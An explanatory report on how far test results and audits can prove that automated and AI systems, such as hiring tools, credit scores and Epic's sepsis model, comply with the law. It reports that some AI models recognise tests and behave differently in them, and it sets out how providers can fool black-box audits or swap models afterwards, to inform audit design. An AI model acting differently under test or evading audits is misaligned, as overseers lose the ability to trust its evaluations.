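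In the EU, the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, 2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court rejected the argument that credit agencies only calculate scores and the lender makes the decision. In that case, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, and SCHUFA wouldn't tell her how it weighted the data behind her score.

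Such a decision is lawful only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent, and requires safeguards. The court included appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures among those safeguards, so validation is relevant evidence. However, the evidence of whether a lender draws strongly on a score has to come from the lender's decisions. If it rejects 98% of applicants below a certain score, whatever else they submit, the agency will have difficulty arguing that the score was only advice.

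In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit assessment. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

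The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the applicant how far different personal data would have changed her result. The agency can find this out by rerunning its system with altered inputs, such as a higher income or a longer time at the same address. This behavioural evidence is useful if the agency tests the model that produced her score and changes her own data, not an average applicant's. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

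## What a sample of test results can establish

A bank that back-tests a predicted default rate can compare it with the defaults that actually occurred. Developers of other systems often report that a model passed every test, which doesn't show how often it would fail in use. Such a result can put a statistical upper limit on the failure rate only if the tests are independent of one another and resemble real use.

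### A clean record

Suppose a developer runs a hiring model on n test CVs and finds no wrong rejections. If the model's true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Except for very small samples, this is close to 3/n.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in a million decisions |
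|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 139,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 300 |

The bound is much weaker for small groups. If people over sixty make up 2% of 1,000 test cases, the test includes only 20 of them, so even with no failures, their failure rate could be as high as 14%. A random sample would need about 50,000 CVs to include 1,000 from this group. It would be easier to add 980 CVs from people over sixty and report their results separately.

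A single failure in 1,000 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.30% to about 0.47%, so a developer that drops one awkward case as a "faulty test" lowers the bound considerably.

The bound means that if the failure rate were above 0.3%, the developer would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). People often misread it as a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.3%. To calculate a probability for the rate, an assessor also needs some view of how likely different rates were before the tests.

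### Very low failure rates

Engineers encountered the limits of testing decades ago in aviation, where a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

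*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculated how long it would take to test such a system. If software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

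Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive few inputs in use but that developers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same calculation gives 1.3 years of testing. A hiring model can also score a million CVs fairly quickly, but someone has to decide whether each answer was right. To support a failure rate of one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million tests without a failure. If an expert takes five minutes to check each one, the checking takes about 125 years of full-time work.

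Repairing faults as testing reveals them tends to bring diminishing gains in reliability. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose developers kept testing and fixing it. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, and the remaining ones rarely cause failures, so they take longer to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

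They also give a simple rule for an assessor who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

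### Adding evidence about the design

An assessor who has good reason to trust a system's design can reach a conclusion with fewer tests, but it is hard to express that trust as a probability without claiming to know too much. In the conservative Bayesian inference used by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states only a limited judgement, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no more than 0.01%. Many probability distributions fit this judgement, and they use the least favourable one.

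Suppose the developer wants to show that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is just above 0.1%. After n clean tests, the odds in favour of the lower rate are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.9999 / 0.999)ⁿ

The odds start at 9 to 1, and each clean test multiplies them by about 1.0009. They reach 19 to 1, a probability of 95%, after about 830 tests. The ordinary bound requires 2,995 clean tests to reach 0.1%. If the assessor starts with 50% confidence, the conservative method requires about 3,270, so weak evidence about the design saves no testing. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no tests, and the case then depends entirely on the design evidence.

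The initial 90% therefore needs its own justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the record of similar systems, simulations, and checks of simple safety components that can stop a self-driving car if its main software fails. Littlewood and Strigini show that if all of a developer's last n projects met their reliability targets and an assessor knows nothing else, the expected chance that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which seems to be enough to justify the initial 90%.

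But those ten projects must be similar to the new one, and long use must have confirmed that each met its target. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that many development methods have such a record. A record would be especially hard to build for hiring models, because employers rarely learn whether the people they rejected would have done the job well.

The number of tests needed can also depend heavily on an assumption chosen for convenience. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compare two ways of showing that software has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 tasks correctly. If the assessor assumes beforehand that every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, 4,602 failure-free tests are enough. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities this assumption gives to three broad ranges of failure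 rates, and takes the worst case within those ranges, the number rises to between about 39,000 and 47,000.

After a developer repairs a fault that caused a test failure, it is usually more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume that the repair changed nothing than to start counting again from zero, though restarting seems strict. If all failure rates are assumed equally likely before testing, keeping one failure in the count raises the required total from 4,602 tests to 9,229.

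### Passing after many attempts

The zero-failure bound also assumes that the developer didn't choose the result from a larger set. Suppose a developer has 20 variants of a model, each with an unacceptable failure rate of 0.3%. Each variant has a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure. If their results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The developer can then truthfully report 1,000 tests without a failure for a variant that is no better than the other 19. As with fairness ratios, the same can happen if the developer tests one model on 20 fresh samples and reports only the best run. The 20 runs together would have about 60 failures in 20,000 tests.

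If the developer discloses all 20 attempts, an assessor can correct for them by requiring 2,000 clean tests of each variant instead of 1,000. This reduces an unfit variant's chance of passing from 5% to 0.25%, so the chance that any of 20 unfit variants passes is about 5%.

A held-out test often requires less testing. The developer uses its ordinary test data to choose a variant, then tests only that variant on 1,000 cases not used in the choice. An unfit variant has a 5% chance of passing this test, no matter how many other variants it beat earlier. But if the variant fails and the developer adjusts the model and retests it on the same cases, those cases are no longer held out.

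Preregistration makes it harder to hide failed attempts. Before testing, the developer records which version it will test, how many cases it will use, what counts as a failure and what result counts as a pass. The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to define their metrics and thresholds in advance, but an assessor can confirm that they did so only if the plan has a reliable date. Medical researchers use public registers for this. Patel, Crusco and colleagues registered the plan for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), their review of hospital prediction models, in PROSPERO, a public database of planned reviews. A register for AI tests would also need to record abandoned tests, since a developer could otherwise register 20 tests and publish only one.

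### What the questions measure

Even a large, preregistered test has little value as evidence if it measures the wrong property. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Its 29 expert reviewers examined how well the benchmarks' creators dealt with construct validity, which is whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure.

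Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers (78.2%) defined the property they were measuring, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of these definitions contested. "Harmlessness" is a typical example. A developer that cites a harmlessness score to support a legal claim has to explain why the benchmark's definition matches the legal duty, and the benchmark's own paper may not help much.

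How benchmark creators choose questions matters just as much for the statistics. The zero-failure bound applies to the population from which the tester drew cases at random, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling even in part. About 39% relied at least partly on data that was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger ones. Similarly, a hiring model could pass 1,000 tests on tidy sample CVs from a careers website and still misread CVs with gaps or foreign qualifications.

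These figures describe research benchmarks, not tests that developers designed for compliance. The reviewers also agreed only moderately when two of them rated the same paper (0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A benchmark without a published validity argument may still be valid, but a developer that relies on it will have to supply the argument.

### Leaked questions

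A language model's training data may include the test questions, and perhaps the answers. Reusing old material in a test makes this more likely. In the same review, 42.6% of the benchmarks reused data from earlier benchmarks, and 38.2% used human exams or other existing sources. Leakage is therefore a widespread risk, though these figures don't show that a particular model has memorised a particular test.

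The effect on a score is easy to calculate if the model gets every leaked question right:

score = leaked share + (1 − leaked share) × true accuracy

If 30% of the questions have leaked and the model answers all of them correctly, it will score 86% even though its accuracy on new questions is 80%. If a model makes no errors on 1,000 questions but has memorised 500 of them, only the other 500 provide evidence about new cases, and the upper bound on its error rate doubles to 0.6%.

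Testers can reduce the risk by keeping questions private. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks that are easy for people, published 112 of its 544 questions and withheld the other 432. If a future model does much better on the published questions than on the private ones, leakage is a likely explanation. A tester who uses a company's online model still has to send it the private questions, so the tester needs some assurance that the company won't train on them.

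### Repeated tries and new wordings

Kelly and colleagues designed their benchmark mainly to measure consistency. It contains 136 groups of four closely related questions that differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. They asked 18 models each question six times. From the results, they estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a group four times.

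| Model | Correct on one try | At least one of 16 correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be correct. A developer could use the same answers to advertise GPT-6.2 Astra as 100%, 98% or 92% accurate, so anyone making a claim about accuracy needs to state how many tries the model had and how many had to succeed.

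The legal duty determines which figure matters. Accuracy on a single try is a reasonable measure of how often a model makes mistakes overall. But if an applicant would have got an interview by listing the same two jobs in a different order, she has a complaint that overall accuracy doesn't address.

The results also show why repeated tries aren't independent tests. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers independently had a 97.8% chance of being correct, it would get all 16 tries at a question right only about 70% of the time. It does much better because its mistakes are concentrated in a few questions. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence when it includes repeated questions. Suppose a developer asks 100 questions ten times each, and the model always gives the same answer to the same question. If all 1,000 answers are correct, the developer still has only 100 independent tests, so the upper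 bound on the error rate is 3%, not 0.3%.

Small changes in a question can greatly affect how often models fail it. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three versions produced only 11 failures combined. A tester who used only one of those three would probably have missed the problem.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the 86% is not an estimate of how reliable these models are in ordinary work. Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, a problem less relevant to a model that reads only text. People answered the original question in each group correctly 90.8% of the time, with one try each.

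Independence is even more doubtful when the tests come from continuous operation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives an invented log in which a car's safety monitor makes six decisions while the distance to an object ahead falls from 24.6 to 20.9 metres. These decisions clearly have much in common, and the researchers call the assumption of independence "only approximate, at best". They also find that records which count failures without separating missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to be cautious.

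According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a longer record of tests without failures can reduce the confidence an assessor is entitled to when the tests may be correlated and the other evidence is weak. One interpretation is that a very long run without failures may be better explained by tests that keep repeating the same easy situation than by a low failure rate. More varied tests would then be worth more than additional tests of the same kind.

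### Epic's sepsis model at other hospitals

In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

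Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported their results, an AUC of 0.63 with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.64. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Random variation can't explain the gap between Epic's AUC and the Michigan result with samples this large.

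The results differed partly because Epic and the researchers measured different things. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on this definition by detecting what a doctor already suspects. The researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic wasn't wrong in its own analysis. Since both the hospital and the definition changed, the study can't show how much each contributed to the drop.

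Later studies confirmed that the model's performance varied widely. Patel and colleagues combined results on 922,754 patients and estimated an average AUC of 0.65, with an interval from 0.61 to 0.70. AUCs at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so even an accurate average is a poor guide to how the model will perform at the next hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside results from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. Developers' figures do sometimes hold up, though. Epic's model for predicting general deterioration had an average AUC of 0.79 in outside studies, almost the same as the 0.80 in Epic's own tests.

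Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. Hospitals train it on their own data, using a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. It outperformed the first version in all four, and its results roughly matched the AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported.

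| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A hospital still can't copy another's settings. If the University of Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend that each hospital validate the model locally.

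The 60% figure also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count by then. The researchers left them out on Epic's advice, because the model's early scores are unreliable without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there.

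The true accuracy may be lower still, because the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered tests and antibiotics for a suspected infection. An alert could prompt those orders, making it more likely to be counted as correct, although sepsis rates didn't rise noticeably after the second version arrived. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version, and more than 100 were still using the first.

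## Whether the tested system is the one in use

Test results for the second version of Epic's sepsis model are weak evidence about the hospitals that still use the first. Results can also go out of date while a product keeps the same name, because the model is only one part of the system that customers use. Any of these changes could alter whom a hiring tool selects:

| Part of the system | Possible change after the test | Who usually makes it |
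|---|---|---|
| Model version | A newer language model replaces the old one | The model's supplier |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | A new line favours recent experience | The tool's provider |
| Filters | The tool stops hiding names on CVs | The provider or the employer |
| Connected tools | The tool starts searching the web for applicants | The provider or the employer |
| Decision threshold | The shortlist shrinks from the top half to the top 5% | The employer |
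| Users | Recruiters stop reading CVs outside the shortlist | The employer |

Updates can greatly change how a system performs. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June on the same questions. OpenAI offered both versions as GPT-4, and the later one did better on some other tasks. In the chatbot that Paul and Nandy checked, the rate of false statements more than doubled after the company updated only the documents the chatbot drew on.

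Sometimes the tested version was never released. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, in LMArena, a website where people vote on anonymous models' answers. It reached second place in April 2025. The public version later ranked 32nd.

### When a change requires a new assessment

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The July 2026 amendment did not change this definition, according to the text published by the Council of the EU (2026).

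CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to choose employees for promotion and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification. The answer is much less clear if the retailer only extends the tool to all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications or lowers the shortlist cutoff in the settings. CERRE also leaves open the case where the vendor swaps the underlying language model.

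The Act's wording adds to the uncertainty. The definition covers changes that affect compliance, while the European Commission's *Recital 128* page refers to any change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system. Switching to a new language model could almost always affect accuracy, so under the recital's wording nearly every switch would require a new assessment. Recitals guide interpretation of the articles but don't override them.

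A provider can avoid reassessment by planning for changes, as device makers do with change control plans. According to the European Commission, Article 43 exempts changes to systems that continue to learn in use if the provider determined those changes in advance and described them in the technical file. The definition of substantial modification also excludes other changes the provider foresaw. This gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as possible, so an assessor should ask for tests across the whole range described. For example, if employers can set the cutoff anywhere from the top half to the top 1%, a test at the median covers only one end of that range.

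For a hiring tool, the provider decides whether its own change is substantial and, if so, carries out the new assessment itself. EU guidance on product law says the provider needn't repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect. This works well for a machine with a new guard rail, but the provider of a language model often can't know which aspects a change affected until it has rerun the tests.

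Continual updates are a further problem for the rule, because many small changes can add up to a large one without any single change being substantial. CERRE therefore suggests that the Commission consider periodic reassessments, but it also warns that too broad a definition of substantial change would discourage providers from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or contributed to the series, though CERRE says its authors work independently. The concern about discouraging improvements has some force against repeating all the paperwork, but much less against rerunning automated tests and comparing the results with those of the version originally assessed.

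Updating one system can also affect another that has not been changed. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one model to estimate surgical risk and a second to detect when patients are getting worse after surgery. The second model's alarm thresholds are set from the first model's scores. If the first model's vendor recalibrates those scores, the second model may miss patients it would previously have caught, even though its own test file is unchanged.

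### Changes made by customers

A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page. The original provider must then supply enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and give targeted access for testing. But CERRE finds no direct duty on the customer to tell the original provider about the change. The original provider could therefore keep citing, in good faith, tests of a system that its customer no longer runs.

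The same article applies when a company turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool. The chatbot's maker has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The company would then have to test a system whose main component it may know little about.

Under separate guidelines, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a model provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few modifications are likely to reach this threshold, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a fifty-thousandth of the threshold.

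The computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether its old test results still hold. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20.

### Volkswagen and the incentive to cheat

A developer that gains from a good result has a reason to show assessors a better system than its customers get. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars. Its software used signals such as steering position and speed to recognise laboratory emissions tests, and ran the full emission controls only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides.

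In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure diesel cars' emissions on the road, and they published the results in 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta that had met the US limit in the laboratory emitted 15 to 35 times that limit on the road. California's regulator investigated and found that a recall hadn't solved the problem. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after US regulators refused to certify its next models without an explanation.

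US and EU law already banned such "defeat devices". In 2020, the CJEU held in case C-693/18 that software which systematically improves emission control during approval tests is a defeat device, even if it occasionally does the same in normal use. The AI Act has no equivalent ban that names such software, but Article 99 sets fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information.

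Something similar has happened with online platforms. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation of Meta's public library of advertisements. Japanese regulators used the library to look for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they searched for, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found. The regulators saw fewer scams without Meta having to check its advertisers systematically.

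Some AI models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them, so test results may not match behaviour in use, even if the developer never intended a difference.

### What a black-box audit can guarantee

In a black-box audit, the auditor only sends inputs and reads outputs. If the same system serves auditors and customers, and nobody changes it afterwards, a random sample supports the usual confidence interval. Without those two assumptions, the sample is very little evidence about the system customers use.

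Suppose an auditor tests a hiring tool on 200 men and 200 women and tolerates a gap of 10 percentage points between their selection rates. The tool's real gap is 20 points. According to Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, a provider that knows the questions must change at least this many answers to pass:

(real gap − tolerated gap) × size of the smaller group

To hide an excess of ten points in a balanced sample of 400 applicants, the provider would need to change 0.10 × 200 = 20 answers. If only 40 of the 400 applicants were women, changing four answers could be enough. To hide an excess of one point in the balanced sample, the provider would need to change only two.

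Comparison data can help the auditor spot false answers, but only if the data stay secret from the provider. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that a provider that knows what the auditor considers plausible can always give answers that look both fair and honest, assuming such answers exist. If none existed, the auditor could conclude that the tool was unfair without asking any questions.

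A provider might also answer the audit honestly and switch models later. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies this case, assuming that the provider never changes an answer it has already given. Suppose the audit covers 200 men and 200 women from a pool of 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and the tool selects 80 of the men and 80 of the women. The provider then installs a model that repeats those 400 answers, selects all the other men in the pool and rejects all the other women. The new model selects 97.6% of the men in the pool and 1.6% of the women, but the auditor would not detect the change by asking the same questions again.

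A provider can change its model after an audit while keeping its answers to the audit questions the same. Researchers have proved that if the provider's models are flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing questions protects against this better than random sampling, because an auditor can't infer anything about the other answers from one answer. Modern models are often very flexible, so an auditor should come back with new questions.

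### Hiding the questions

Godinot and colleagues (2026) propose a way to make false answers riskier for the provider. The provider answers a large set of questions, say 2,000, and commits to its answers cryptographically so that it can't change them. The auditor then retrieves 400 of them by a method that hides which ones it chose. Retrieving one answer from a 128 MiB database takes only about 28 milliseconds. The auditor also plants some questions whose true answers it already knows, for example from an ordinary customer account.

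With ten planted questions that the provider can't recognise, the auditor has about a 40% chance of catching a provider that gives 20 false answers among 400. If the auditor hides its choice of sample, a provider that wants a 95% chance of passing has to change extra answers in case the sample is unfavourable. When the tool selects about half of all applicants, the provider must change roughly 170 of the 2,000 answers, which raises the auditor's chance of catching it to about 60%. A provider that accepts a 50% chance of passing needs to change only about 100 answers. That is still 5% of the total, so the auditor's chance stays at about 40%.

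Godinot and colleagues report that their method often roughly doubles the chance of detection. This estimate is probably too high, because they assume enough changes to pass reliably, and fewer may be enough. In a dataset where the smaller group made up only 8% of cases, the chance remained very small even with 50 planted questions.

### Access and unannounced checks

An auditor with more access has to take less on trust. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should also get white-box access, meaning the weights and internal activations, and "outside-the-box" access to documents, code and training data. With the weights, an auditor can run any number of tests without revealing the questions, and can try stronger attacks. But the results apply only to those weights, so the auditor still has to establish that the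 company uses the same weights, prompt and filters for its customers.

Logs of real decisions are more directly relevant to discrimination law. An auditor can use them to calculate selection rates at the thresholds employers actually used. However, the company writes the logs, so the auditor should compare a random sample with records held by others, such as the letters applicants received.

Unannounced sampling tests the system in actual use. An auditor could submit test applications through an employer's normal website over several weeks, using different names and addresses. If the company can't tell them from real ones, the results describe the live system at that time, including its filters and settings. The method is slow, and with a few hundred applications per employer it can detect only fairly large differences in how groups are treated. The auditor can also plant the same applications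 in a formal audit and compare the results.

### What cryptography and secure hardware can prove

The easiest technical remedy is a better record. The software described in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* stores hashes that tie each result to a version, a list of the other software used, and the threshold for each result. A digital signature adds proof of who issued the record, but neither hashes nor a signature can prove that the issuer ran the test honestly.

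Kareem and Çeliktaş extend this to individual decisions. Their system signs a record of each prediction, together with the applicant's data and the version of the rules in force, and links the records so that later changes can be detected. This would make it hard for a lender to rewrite a decision after a complaint. But the design assumes that the issuer is honest, so a lender that enters false data from the start still gets a valid signature.

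Secure hardware can close part of this gap. The chip runs a program in a protected area and signs a statement of which code and weights it loaded. If the provider uses such chips for both the test and the live service, an auditor can check that the two match. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) tested models with up to 70 billion parameters on Nvidia's H100 chips and found that this protection slowed most typical queries by less than 7%. The auditor must trust the chip's manufacturer and check that the signed code includes the prompt and filters.

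A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require that trust. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, similar to a hash, and then proves mathematically that the committed model gave a certain answer or has a certain property, without revealing the weights. Researchers have produced such proofs to show that a decision tree was trained fairly and, more recently, that a model is fair on the data it receives in use.

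The computing time needed for a proof rises steeply with the size of the model. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) describes a proof for one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters that took just under 15 minutes to generate. At that speed, proving one run for each of 10,000 applicants would take a single machine over 100 days. Newer methods may be faster, but for now it is more practical to prove a random sample of decisions that the auditor picks after they are made.

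None of these techniques improves the test itself. A provider could prove that its committed model has equal selection rates on a dataset that contains hardly anyone over fifty. A record can also preserve a mistake. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, whose first author founded the company behind the software, gives a credit scoring example in which the data passed a gender check with a ratio of 0.818 against a threshold of 0.80. But the paper also reports favourable outcomes for 35.16% of women and 27.68% of men, a ratio of 0.787, which should have failed. For age, the threshold was only 0.50, so the data could have passed even if one age group's rate of favourable outcomes was little more than half of another's.

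## Which standard of proof test results can meet

Suppose a hiring tool passes an auditor's test on a large sample of applicants, and the auditor confirms that employers use the version tested. Whether this is strong enough evidence for the legal claim still depends on what the law requires, how often the test passes systems that break the law, and how much harm a mistake would do.

### Five regimes compared

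| | AI Act (high-risk systems) | GDPR (anonymous models) | Discrimination law | US medical devices | US credit scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to prove | The system meets the Act's requirements, such as "appropriate" accuracy | Nobody is likely to get personal data out of the model | A practice disadvantages a group without justification | The device is safe and effective for its intended use | The model predicts default well enough for its use |
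| Who tests | The provider, and for some systems a notified body | The developer | Experts for both sides | The manufacturer | The lender |
| Thresholds fixed in advance? | Yes, by the provider | No | No, only rough guides | Yes, in a good trial | By the lender itself |
| Real outcomes checked? | Only after sale | Rarely, since leaks can go unnoticed | Yes for selection, seldom for job performance | Often against a specialist's diagnosis, seldom against later health | Yes, for people who got loans |
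| Who bears the burden? | The provider, unless it follows a cited standard | The controller | The applicant first, then the employer | The manufacturer | The lender, if it wants to score age; the general guidance isn't enforceable |
| Cost of a mistake | Many employers use an unfit tool, or a useful one stays off the market | Private data leak for good, or a developer takes on needless duties | A victim gets nothing, or an employer pays for a lawful practice | Patients go undiagnosed, or wait longer for a useful device | The lender loses money, or refuses people who would have repaid |

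The comparison fails where no later event can show whether the test was right. A bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, and the IDx-DR trial could check the software against expert readings of better images. No similar check can show whether a hiring tool's accuracy was "appropriate" or its human oversight effective, so a regulator can't copy the FDA's methods for every duty in the AI Act. Buscemi and colleagues verify oversight entirely through procedures and records, and they regard such controls and tests as complementary, with neither ranking above the other.

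The regimes also differ in who is harmed by a mistake. A bank that underestimates defaults loses its own money, so it has a good reason to test its predictions honestly. A vendor loses little when its hiring tool rejects a good applicant, and neither the vendor nor the employer is likely to find out. A company's own tests are therefore better evidence about defaults than about unfair rejections, including a bank's unfair rejections of loan applicants.

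Some decision-makers can also act on incomplete evidence. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is finished if it pays more attention to the model's limits, for example by restricting its use or monitoring it closely. A court, however, must treat a fact as either proved or not proved. Ross (2021), in *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence*, quotes the British judge Lord Hoffmann, who called the law "a binary system in which the only values are 0 and 1". If the party with the burden of proof fails to prove a fact, the court treats it as not having happened. The same test result could therefore justify cautious use of a model at a bank but be too weak to prove compliance in court.

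### How far a pass should move belief

Suppose 70% of hiring tools comply with some requirement, and a test passes 95% of compliant tools and 30% of non-compliant ones. Out of 1,000 tools, 665 of the 700 compliant ones pass, and so do 90 of the other 300. A tool that passes therefore has a 665 in 755 chance of being compliant, or 88%. In terms of odds, the calculation is

(0.70 / 0.30) × (0.95 / 0.30) ≈ 7.4

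To raise the probability to 95%, the test would have to pass fewer than about 12% of non-compliant tools. Passing more of the compliant tools would hardly help, since the probability would reach only 89% even if the test passed all of them. The share of tools that comply matters much more. If it were only 30%, a pass on the original test would raise the probability to just 58%.

A second test with the same error rates would raise the figure from 88% to 96% if its errors were independent of the first test's. If both tests miss the same faults, the figure stays at 88%.

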